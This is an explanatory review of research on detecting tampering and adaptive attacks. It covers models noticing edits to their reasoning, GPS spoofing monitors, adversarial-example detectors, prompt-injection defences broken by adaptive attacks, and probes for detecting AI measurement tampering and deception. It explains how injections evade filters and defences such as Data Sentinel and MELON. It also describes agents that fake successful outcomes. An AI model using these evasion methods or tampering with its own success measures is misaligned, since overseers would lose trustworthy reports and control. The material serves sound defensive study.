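Researchers often edit a model's written reasoning to see how the edit affects its answer. If the model notices the edit, it may behave differently and spoil the test. An informal 2025 study by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues found that two models rarely flagged such edits, though they noticed more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed up by testing four large open models on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

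Half the trials contained altered reasoning, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a warning, the models detected the changes no better than chance. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better than chance, and often the difference was not significant. This was true even for some drastic changes, such as deleting the second half of the reasoning or replacing all of it with another model's. Models were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than changes to another model's, so they were probably detecting oddities in the text rather than recognising their own work.

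In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change they had made and asked them to locate it. The models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or reworded step in only a few per cent. When the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the rest, detection fell well below chance.

Some of these failures matter little, because rewording a step without changing its meaning shouldn't change the model's answer. Others may be unavoidable, because the KL divergence between altered and unaltered reasoning is close to zero when the model could easily have written the replacement itself.

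### Words that the model did not choose

That study did not include the strongest commercial models because their developers do not let outsiders edit the models' hidden reasoning. Some of these developers do allow prefilling, in which a user writes part of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefilling in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They first found harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters, then prefilled a reply that favoured the other option. After the model had continued the reply, they asked it whether it had written all of the text.

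Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never raised a false alarm on untouched text. In 25% of trials with altered reasoning, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. Conversely, when the researchers had written the start of its answer, it recognised the insertion but still went along with it in 28% of trials. The model was asked about insertions after it had answered, so a correct reply does not show that it could have noticed them before acting.

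A model might recognise words inserted into its output by rereading the text and judging whether it would have said them, or by consulting some trace of what it had been about to say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, separated these possibilities by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and name a word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident.

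Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. The model was therefore relying at least partly on an internal trace of its earlier intention. It can compare this trace with the text, but common-mode corruption that alters both can make them agree.

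### The effect of asking directly

Most of these studies ask the model whether something has changed, and the question can distort the result. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) altered the activations of a small Llama model and asked whether it had detected anything. The alteration made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, which accounted for all of its apparent success. They also asked which of ten sentences they had altered, a question that a general bias towards yes would not help the model answer. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

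Lindsey had checked Claude Opus 4.1 for a general bias toward answering yes by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found that adding concepts did not increase yes answers. After being told that researchers might insert "thoughts", the model noticed and named an added concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, adding concepts raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

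Asking a model about tampering also tells it what to look for. With the most helpful prompt that Wang and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. When they replaced part of a conversation and only asked models to continue, almost none pointed out the change. The low unprompted rate is the relevant one for an agent working alone. A monitor could ask about tampering at every step, but warning models in advance also made them more likely to deny writing text that was their own.

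A correct answer may also rest on an irrelevant clue. In one test, the evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in some of the inserted messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the text was not its own. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded.

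## Trials against attackers who adapt to the detector

The agents in those experiments received wrong values and altered text that were not designed to evade a monitor. Attackers who adapt to the monitor are a much harder test.

### Why tests with fixed attacks overstate security

Suppose a filter blocks 98 of 100 known attack texts, a detection rate of 98% on that list. An attacker who can try all 100 will find the two that work and can use them every time. Even if no text worked reliably and each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

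*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of testing language-model defences with either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose automated attack that has little computing power and isn't adapted to the defence. Developers often build a defence from examples of known attacks, so a test on similar examples mostly measures how well the defence fits them. Nasr and colleagues prefer to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the defence's design. They add that a trial can show only that capable attackers tried hard to break a defence and failed, which doesn't prove it secure.

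A trial can also be too harsh if it gives the attackers more information or more attempts than anyone would have in practice. A success rate therefore means little unless we know what the attackers knew, what they could see and how many times they could try.

### A yacht steered with false GPS signals

*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* describes a June 2013 trial in which Bhatti and Humphreys diverted a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. False signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways, as if carried by a current. The captain steered to correct the apparent drift, which took the real yacht away from its planned line. The displayed position stayed within 200 metres of that line throughout. The false drift was 0.5 metres per second until the yacht was 200 metres off course, then 2 metres per second until it was 700 metres off.

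The captain was cooperating, so the trial did not test whether an unsuspecting crew would notice the attack. The attackers' equipment was also on board, which gave them the unusual advantage of knowing the ship's true position. Bhatti and Humphreys think an attacker who is not on board could track a ship by radar well enough to carry out the attack.

A crew can check GPS by dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its heading and its speed through the water. The two positions normally drift apart because wind and current also move the ship, so a false drift of 0.5 metres per second (about one knot) is easy to mistake for a current. Near a coast, the crew can also compare radar reflections from the shore and buoys with the chart. But the match is often poor even when nothing is wrong, so many crews don't attempt the comparison or don't trust it. Radar can't reach the shore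 from more than about 20 kilometres away. The positions other ships report by radio don't help much either, since they also depend on satellite navigation and are easy to falsify.

Bhatti and Humphreys designed a monitor that makes the best use of the compass, the speed log and a model of how currents change. At fixed intervals, it tests the innovation, which is the gap between the GPS position and the predicted one. If the tests are close together, the false drift between them is too small to stand out, but if they are far apart, the attacker can finish before the next test.

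Suppose a ship must stay within 3 kilometres of its planned track, and the crew accepts one false alarm a month. For false drifts of 0.1 to 1 metre per second, the best interval is about 100 minutes, and the worst attack still passes the limit undetected 67% of the time. It succeeds more than 90% of the time if the limit is 400 metres or less, and almost never if the limit is 7 kilometres or more. Such a monitor could protect a ship with plenty of open water around it, but not one entering a harbour.

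The researchers later ran the monitor on the yacht's recorded data, with a limit of 200 metres and a test every 250 seconds. At the slower drift, the yacht reached that limit in about seven minutes, which left time for only one or two tests. They tried five timings for the tests, and the monitor missed the slow stage in all five. In four, it detected the faster stage before the yacht was 700 metres off course. The speed log was broken that day, so the calculation assumed a constant speed.

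Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any monitor limited to a ship's usual navigation sensors could detect a slow attack in time. They recommend adding a receiver that checks the signals, for example by using two antennas to detect which direction they come from. Signals from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction, whereas real satellites are spread across the sky.

### Movement that the attacker cannot predict

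Currents helped hide the attack on the yacht because it did not measure them directly. Gusts of wind can instead help reveal an attack on an aircraft, because its inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) measure the resulting motion, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. These sensors need no radio signal, so false GPS signals cannot change what they measure.

To forge a believable GPS signal, an attacker has to start from the aircraft's true position and add a false offset. If a gust lifts the aircraft by 5 centimetres, the inertial sensors register the movement and a genuine signal includes it, but a signal calculated for a smooth approach path does not. The forgery also causes more such movement, because the autopilot descends when the false position is too high, and the inertial sensors measure that descent too.

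Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, tested this idea in a simulation of a Boeing 747 on approach. Their monitor adds up the squared differences between the GPS measurements and the positions predicted from inertial data. They set its false alarm probability to one in a million. The simulated attacker knew the error characteristics of the aircraft's sensors and could track the aircraft with an instrument such as a laser. The researchers calculated the sequence of false signals most likely to cause a height error above 10 metres without triggering an alarm.

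If the attacker tracked the aircraft perfectly and without delay, a 140-second attack had about a 6 in a million chance of succeeding. For attacks shorter than 135 seconds, the chance was less than 1 in 10 million. Longer attacks eventually became dangerous, because the attacker could introduce the error more slowly and spoil the aircraft's calibration of its inertial sensors. But when the tracking error had a standard deviation above 4 millimetres, the chance of success stayed below one in a billion. Tanıl and colleagues consider such precise tracking unrealistic with existing lasers, radars or cameras.

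Such small errors matter because the monitor accumulates them. Suppose the normal innovation has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and the attacker's tracking adds an independent error of half a centimetre. The average squared innovation rises from 1 to 1.25. After 100 readings, the expected sum is 125 instead of 100, which is less than two standard deviations above normal. After 1,000 readings, the expected sum is 1,250 instead of 1,000, which is 5.6 standard deviations above normal.

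The gusts act like a watermark on a plant's commands, except that the defender doesn't have to add them. They have the same weakness, because a spoofer with perfect tracking could add a false offset to the live signal instead of replacing it.

The simulation assumed that tracking errors were independent from one reading to the next. Errors that changed slowly would look more like smooth motion and take longer to detect. Tanıl and colleagues also assumed that the monitor was running before the attack began, and they note that their bound may not hold otherwise.

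Cars have a similar advantage on uneven roads. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, by Clements, Yoder and Humphreys, relies on bumps and small steering movements, which shift a car's antenna by centimetres. A receiver can measure the phase of a satellite's carrier wave to within millimetres, so the monitor can compare these shifts with the car's inertial data.

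Clements and colleagues simulated attacks on recorded drives in Austin, Texas, by replacing satellite measurements with ones from a fraction of a second earlier or later. They assumed that the attacker could cancel every genuine signal and send each false one from the right direction, which might take a fleet of drones. This is the worst case for signal quality, but not for how closely the attacker tracks the car, because the false signals contain the car's small movements from the wrong moment.

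They reported three versions of an attack on a car pulling away from a traffic light. The most subtle moved the calculated position by only half a metre in ten seconds. The monitor detected all three versions within a second with an industrial-grade inertial sensor and within two seconds with a consumer-grade one. Earlier methods that compared positions instead of carrier phases took 15 seconds in one study and three minutes in another.

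These results depend heavily on the street. Clements and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value the monitor reached without an attack on fairly open streets. This guaranteed no false alarms in the same data, but the whole dataset covers only a little over an hour of driving. Among tall buildings, reflected signals made the values without an attack much higher. With a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms there, the better sensor would have missed the most subtle attack, and the cheaper one would have caught only the least subtle. An attacker could wait for the car to reach such a street.

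### Detectors for altered images

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers struggled to build classifiers that resist such changes, so many tried to detect the altered images instead. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and defeated them all. Such a detector is usually a neural network, or a statistic calculated from one, so an attacker can look for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector at once.

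Florian Tramèr later argued that this kind of detection is nearly as hard as classifying altered images correctly. Suppose that a system accepts clean images and labels them correctly. If someone alters an image by up to 8 units, the system either rejects it or still gives the right label. We could use this system to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4 units:

1. Take an image that someone may have altered by up to 4 units.
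2. Search all the images within 4 units of it for one that the system accepts.
3. Use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within 4 units. Any image it finds is at most 8 units from the original, so its label must be right. The search could take impossibly long, so this is not a practical classifier. Still, if a detector is robust at a given distance, robust classification is possible at half that distance. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the robustness claimed for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

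Detection has not turned out to be an easy way around the problem. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that variants of simple, known attacks still regularly break defences published at leading conferences. They make an exception for training that repeatedly searches for the most damaging changes, but this protects only against the kinds of change it searches for. It works by making the classifier itself more robust, so it does not show that a separate detector would work.

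### Illusory attacks on learning agents

Illusory attacks keep an agent's observations statistically close to normal, but can still change them a great deal. Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a task that lasts one step. The world starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses between two actions, one of which is right for A and the other for B. Without an attack, its average return is 1. This fits a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and nothing for a wrong action:

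1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

An attacker who always shows the agent the wrong state reduces its return to 0. But the agent then sees A two thirds of the time instead of one third, which a monitor can eventually detect. The illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees each state as often as it would without an attack:

probability of seeing A = 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

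probability of seeing B = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The KL divergence is zero, so no test of these observations can reveal the attack. The agent acts correctly only when the state is B and the attacker shows B, which happens a third of the time. Its return is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. To be undetectable, the attacker has to cut the agent's return to a sixth of normal.

Even the detectable attack would make the agent choose the wrong action in every episode for about 40 episodes before an alarm. That estimate comes from the delay formula for CUSUM, using the attack's KL divergence of about 0.23 per episode and a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 episodes.

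The illusory attack works because the starting state is random. If the world always started in A, the agent would know at once that an observation of B was wrong. In longer tasks, the false observations must also change believably in response to the agent's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a model of the environment and can observe how the agent behaves. They constructed some attacks that were undetectable in principle and trained others to keep the KL divergence within a limit chosen to suit the detector's sensitivity in each environment.

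The researchers tested the attacks in four standard simulations, which involved balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), controlling a pendulum (Pendulum), and moving a one-legged robot (Hopper) and a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah). The agent used Haider's prediction-based monitor with CUSUM, set to a false alarm rate of 3%. The monitor detected nearly all attacks from two older methods, which limit the size of each change but not its effect on the statistics. It rarely detected the trained illusory attacks. The older attacks reduced the agent's reward more when the researchers ignored detection, but illusory attacks did the most harm on average when detected attacks were counted as harmless.

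Making the agents less sensitive to altered observations was not enough either. One such method, randomised smoothing, improved performance by an average of 61% under small attacks but only 15% under larger ones.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten people who were unfamiliar with adversarial attacks. After watching a normal example, the participants judged whether each further video showed the same system. They identified the older attacks with high accuracy, but judged illusory attacks to be normal almost as often as runs without an attack. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily have missed a modest difference.

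The simulated attackers could alter everything the agent observed, so the results do not rule out detection with a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. In *CIVA*, a later paper, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used full access to an agent's model to reduce a simulated walking robot's reward by 26% without changing any pixel by more than about a tenth of its range. They measured how smooth the changes were and how closely the images resembled the originals, but these measurements do not show whether a monitor would have detected the changes.

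### Twelve defences for language models

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in a web page, file or message so that an agent will follow them instead of its user. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences, each meant to stop one of these two. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's automated attacks used feedback from earlier attempts and a lot of computing power.

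| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

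The defences were tested on different tasks, so the table doesn't reliably rank them. Its success rates were measured after a search for a working attack, so they don't give the chance that any single attempt will succeed. They are still much higher than the rates for fixed attacks. Against a standard set of prompt injections, MetaSecAlign had allowed 2% to succeed, and the prompt-based defences as few as 1%.

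Only the filters and the secret checks are monitors in the strict sense, since the other defences try to make the model ignore the attack. The filters are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notices, and a filter that doesn't know the user's task couldn't block these without also blocking many legitimate notices. The automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide, but people also produced 123 successful injections against the filters under the strictest conditions.

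Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. The successful attacks let this model repeat the key but redefined the user's task. For example, when asked to judge the mood of a message, the main model classified it as spam or not.

MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with an unrelated request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the material probably caused them. An injection can avoid detection by taking effect in only one run. Attackers who did not know about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the design secret would have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks.

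More than 500 people also took part in an online contest to break the defences. Where Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with an automated search, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and at least one person succeeded in every case. A person may therefore still break a defence that survives an automated search.

### Pop-ups that conceal where they lead

Web agents often look at screenshots, so an attacker can put instructions in an image. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences with pop-ups that looked like ordinary requests to sign in, prove the user was human or allow notifications. The pop-ups' buttons led to harmful pages or downloads, but the screenshots did not show the destinations. An attack counted as successful only if the agent typed text into a false login page, granted a permission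 or requested a file before any alarm.

The trials used copies of pages from ten websites and two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees only the screenshot, while a browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but could not inspect its model's internals. A program revised the pop-ups for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses. Each rate in the table comes from 540 runs.

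| Defence | Browser-use agent: fixed attack | Browser-use agent: adapted attack | Computer-use agent: fixed attack | Computer-use agent: adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a detector using image statistics and text | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, a check on each proposed action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
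| ICD, examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Three sets of warnings in the prompt | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |

Across all the defences tested, adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. Adaptation explains only part of this result, because most defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups. When Zhang and colleagues used older pop-ups that openly stated the harmful task, several defences reduced the success rate to nearly zero, but concealing the purpose was enough to defeat most of them. Besides evading detection, the program could adapt the pop-ups to be more persuasive to the agent.

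SnapGuard shows how a test with fixed attacks can mislead. The detector stopped most of the original attacks, but nearly all of its alarms came from a check on how complex the image was. This check flagged the attack pages because they happened to be plain and some screenshots had uniform borders. These features are not signs of deception, so changing the page's appearance was enough to evade the detector.

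A detector that sees only the screenshot also cannot tell a false sign-in request from a real one when they look identical and differ only in where the button leads. A rule that compared the button's destination with the site the user had chosen might catch the false request, but a better image model could not.

The agents used models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without a defence, about nine in ten attacks succeeded against the main model. More capable models might be more cautious, so these rates may not apply to them.

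### What imperfect detectors still stop

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks are copies of known ones and 100 are adapted to the filter, and all would succeed without it. If the filter stops 98% of the copies and 10% of the adapted attacks, 18 copies and 90 adapted attacks get through. The filter has stopped 892 of the 1,000 attacks, even though a skilled attacker would usually get past it.

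This benefit shrinks if skilled attackers share their work. Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups adapted to one agent and its defences and used them unchanged against two other agents with the same defences. The pop-ups succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average, depending on the agent. Someone with no access to the target could therefore use a similar system to adapt an attack.

Detectors can also interrupt legitimate work. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, yet 74% of adapted attacks on that agent still succeeded. The other detectors raised no alarms in 60 harmless runs, but their false alarm rate could still be as high as about 5% per run.

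Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero, but they compared it with the rate for the original fixed pop-ups, so the result does not show how the retrained detector would handle a new round of adaptation. The detector's false alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and to 76.7% for the browser-use agent. Even at 38.9%, if one pop-up in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than three in 1,000 alarms would be for malicious pop-ups.

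## Experiments on detecting tampered measurements of success

In those trials, an outsider forged the agent's observations. An agent can also corrupt them itself, by making every measurement of its success positive even though the task has failed. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test whether a detector could recognise such cases from a language model's internal computations.

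### Measurements that can all be wrong

Each case in the datasets consists of a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome, and a label recording whether the outcome really occurred. In the trusted set, which is simple enough for people to understand, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set is harder, and in some cases every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. A detector can learn from the texts and measurements in both sets, but the true labels of the untrusted set are used only to score the detector.

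This division mirrors a common order of training. An AI first learns by copying people, whose actions its overseers understand. It then learns by trial and error from rewards, and its actions may become too complicated for the overseers to follow.

Roger and colleagues score detectors only on untrusted cases where every measurement is positive, because an AI trained for reward has a reason to make failure look like success but not the reverse. Their AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random real success above a random false one.

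One dataset turns the vault scenario of Christiano and colleagues into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, a list containing an object called Diamond. A protector then takes one to four actions, and a robber takes three to five. At the end, the program prints the highest shine and the highest hardness among the objects in the vault, along with a description of the contents. A diamond has a shine and a hardness of 5, so the measurements are positive if both numbers are 5 and the description includes the word "Diamond". The diamond is really safe only if it is still in the list.

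In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list. The robber takes the last object, which is the glass, so all three measurements are correctly positive. In another program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and makes the vault always report a shine of 5 and a description that mentions a diamond. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements remain positive.

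Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates for such actions. The 5,000 trusted training programs use only the 29 templates that never produce a positive measurement without a diamond. The 20,000 untrusted programs also use the other 76. The test set leaves out ambiguous programs, in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These made up half of the generated data, so the test is less ambiguous than real use would be.

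The other three datasets have the same structure. The last column of the table gives the share of untrusted training cases with all-positive measurements in which the outcome did not occur.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and description | 20% |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes a target profit | An auditor's visit to the bank's website, call to the bank and review of transactions | 45% |
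| Text properties | A text meets a condition, such as being technical | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | 9% |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Five to ten test cases | 11% |

GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what the auditor would find, and decided whether the account really held the money, so the truth labels in that dataset are one model's judgement. In the text dataset, a language model rewrites a passage according to a list of rules. One rule adds all three features if the passage meets the condition, but other rules can add similar features when it does not. Roger and colleagues themselves call this dataset very artificial and convoluted.

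### Finding false successes without labelled examples

Most of the methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. As with the predictor in the ELK problem, this model's activations may represent what really happened. A probe is a simple classifier that scores a case by a weighted sum of those activations. It is hard to find weights that make the score track what really happened instead of the measurements.

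The obvious approach is to train a model or a probe on the trusted set. Like an ELK reporter trained on simple cases, it may track the measurements instead of the truth. The approach works only if the truth is easier to learn than the measurements and the untrusted cases are not too different from the trusted ones. Another simple approach uses the confidence of the model that predicts the measurements, assuming it will be more confident of a positive result when that result has a normal cause.

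Roger and colleagues' most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, uses failed attempts at tampering, in which the measurements disagree. For example, if the shine is 5 but the hardness is 1, something has probably interfered with the measurements. The method trains a probe to distinguish these mixed results from trusted cases, on the assumption that successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model.

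A "dirtiness" probe instead learns to separate trusted cases with all-positive measurements from untrusted ones. Many of the untrusted cases are real successes, so this does not directly teach the probe to recognise tampering. The method assumes that false successes differ more from the trusted cases than real successes do, and so receive more extreme scores.

A third kind of probe, called probing after concept erasure (PACE), first removes information about the measurements from the activations. It takes the difference between the average activations of untrusted cases with all-positive measurements and those of the other untrusted cases. If n is a vector of length 1 in that direction, each list of activations z becomes

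z′ = z − (z·n)n

The probe then learns from the trusted cases.

Suppose only two activations matter. The first is 10 if all the measurements are positive and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is gone. Trusted successes are at (10, 1) and trusted failures at (0, 0), so an ordinary probe relies almost entirely on the first activation. It gives a false success, at (10, 0), nearly the same score as a real one.

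If one apparent success in five is false, the average for apparent successes is (10, 0.8). Removing the direction from (0, 0) to that average leaves each case with one number, about −0.2 for a real success, 0 for an ordinary failure and 0.8 for a false success. A probe that learns from trusted cases to label −0.2 "safe" and 0 "gone" will correctly label 0.8 "gone". If half the apparent successes were false, the real ones would be at −0.5 and the false ones at 0.5, so the trusted cases would be easier to separate. In the vault experiments, PACE also beat the other methods when false successes were common relative to real ones.

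Exclusion fine-tuning trains the whole model. The model learns to predict each measurement separately in every case. It learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive using only trusted cases and untrusted cases where at least one is negative, so it is never trained to call a false success a success. Roger and colleagues hoped it would base its overall answer on the diamond's presence, which can explain all three measurements at once, instead of on separate signs of tampering.

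### Good scores on the vault, poor ones on code

All four methods beat the simple approaches on the vault programs. Probing for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. To estimate the best achievable score, Roger and colleagues fitted a probe to the true labels, which nobody would have in practice. They write in their discussion that the best methods almost match this probe's score, but in their results section that the best methods are not close to it.

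On the stories, the ceiling was nearly perfect. Probing for evidence of tampering came closest but fell well short, and the dirtiness probe and PACE did somewhat worse. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. A probe fitted to trusted stories had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it tended to rank false successes above real ones. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering clearly beat the simple approaches but was still far from the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest ones.

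The models predicted the measurements much less accurately in the two datasets where detection was hardest, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.84, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for the vault and the stories. A model that cannot predict whether a program will pass its tests has probably not computed whether the program is correct. Mixed test results are also poor evidence of tampering, because an honest programmer's mistake can cause them too.

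Some further tests give reason for caution about the vault results. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the detectors did about as well as before, so the models were mostly finding patterns in the generated programs rather than using what they knew about Python. A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning, without the part that predicts measurements separately for apparent successes, had an AUROC of 0.90, about the same as the full method. The original reasoning therefore probably does not explain why the method works.

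In one version of the stories, each text stated whether the auditor would find inconsistent measurements or other signs of interference. The probe for evidence of tampering could then learn "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "someone tampered", and it failed on tampering that left no evidence. Training the whole model instead of a probe worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions. But a designer would need to know the problem was present to choose the right method.

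### What such a detector could be used for

A detector needs a threshold before anyone can act on its scores. On the vault programs, Roger and colleagues modelled the scores of apparent successes as a mixture of two normal distributions, one for real successes and one for false ones. They used this mixture to choose a threshold that should miss 5% of false successes, without using the true labels. In practice, the tampering probe missed 3.8% and the dirtiness probe missed 3.5%.

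A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 still raises many false alarms. If the scores for real and false successes were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught 95% of false successes would also reject about 33% of real ones. If 100 of 500 apparent successes were false, the detector would accept 268 real successes and 5 false ones, reducing the share of false successes from 20% to under 2%. This could be very useful in training, where developers can discard some good examples. But if only one apparent success in 1,000 were false, about 3 alarms in 1,000 would be correct.

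The methods judge a case from its text alone, without its measurements, so an overseer could use one to check a plan before the agent carries it out. The stories come closest to testing this, since each describes a plan but not its execution. But if a plan could cause a disaster in a single step, the detector would have to be reliable on that particular plan, not just score well on average, and the plan might be unlike anything in its training data.

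### When trusted examples fit two answers

A detector trained on trusted cases can fail even if the model's activations contain the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied probes for detecting deception in tasks with two possible answers. In the cases used to fit an ordinary truth probe, the true answer was always the one the model was supposed to give. The labels for the true answer and the expected answer were therefore identical, and fitting a probe to either set gave the same result.

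The prescribed answer differs from the truth when the model is supposed to give a false answer. If only two answers are possible, they are then opposites, so a probe that predicts the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.9 predicts the truth with an AUROC of 0.1. The activations can still contain the truth when the score is that low. *The Truth Was Never Gone* fitted probes to both compliant and deceptive cases, with randomised codes for the answers. These probes predicted the truth perfectly from the model's final layer, where the ordinary probes scored near zero. This solution requires labelled examples of deception, which the trusted set in the tampering benchmark lacks.

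Another approach is to learn several possible rules and decide between them later. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) trains two or more classifiers to agree on the trusted cases but disagree confidently on some untrusted ones. Suppose there are 100 untrusted programs and the designer assumes that the two rules disagree on at least 10. The method picks the five programs that the first classifier is most likely to call safe and the second unsafe, and the five where the opposite is most likely, then trains the classifiers to disagree more strongly on those ten. Ideally, one classifier ends up tracking the diamond and the other the measurements.

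Tampering usually makes measurements look better than the truth, so most disagreements should go in one direction. Daniels and colleagues have a version that does not assume equal numbers in each direction, but it still needs a lower limit on how often the rules disagree. In tests on six other image and text datasets, assuming a limit of 50% worked best when the rules disagreed at least that often and poorly when they disagreed less. A limit of 10% worked best when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as disagreement became more common.

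The paper describes the method's performance on the tampering benchmark as competitive, even though the method did not use the untrusted measurements. Someone still has to decide which classifier tracks the truth, and the paper suggests using a small number of true labels from the new cases. That could work if people can investigate a few cases thoroughly, and they could choose cases where the classifiers disagree. If nobody can establish the truth in any untrusted case, the designer can treat disagreement only as a sign of uncertainty.

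### Unusual activity inside a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, looks for answers that a model reaches in an unusual way, without trying to find a representation of the truth inside the model. If a model normally predicts a picture of a diamond because it predicts that a diamond will be there, its activations may look different when it predicts the same picture because the camera has been tampered with.

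In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer correctly when a question contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group. They then had to detect when the model used the faulty rule on harder questions with new names from both groups.

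Without new names, a detector can succeed by recognising a name. In an earlier test by the research organisation EleutherAI, normal questions always contained "Alice" and the others always contained "Bob", and a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. With a larger set of names, the best detector trained only on trusted data averaged 0.87 on Mistral. Detectors that could also examine the unlabelled test questions as a group reached 0.94, but an agent that must detect the first anomaly as it happens has no such group.

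The later paper's results depended heavily on the task and the model. The table gives the average and best AUROC across the detectors tested.

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
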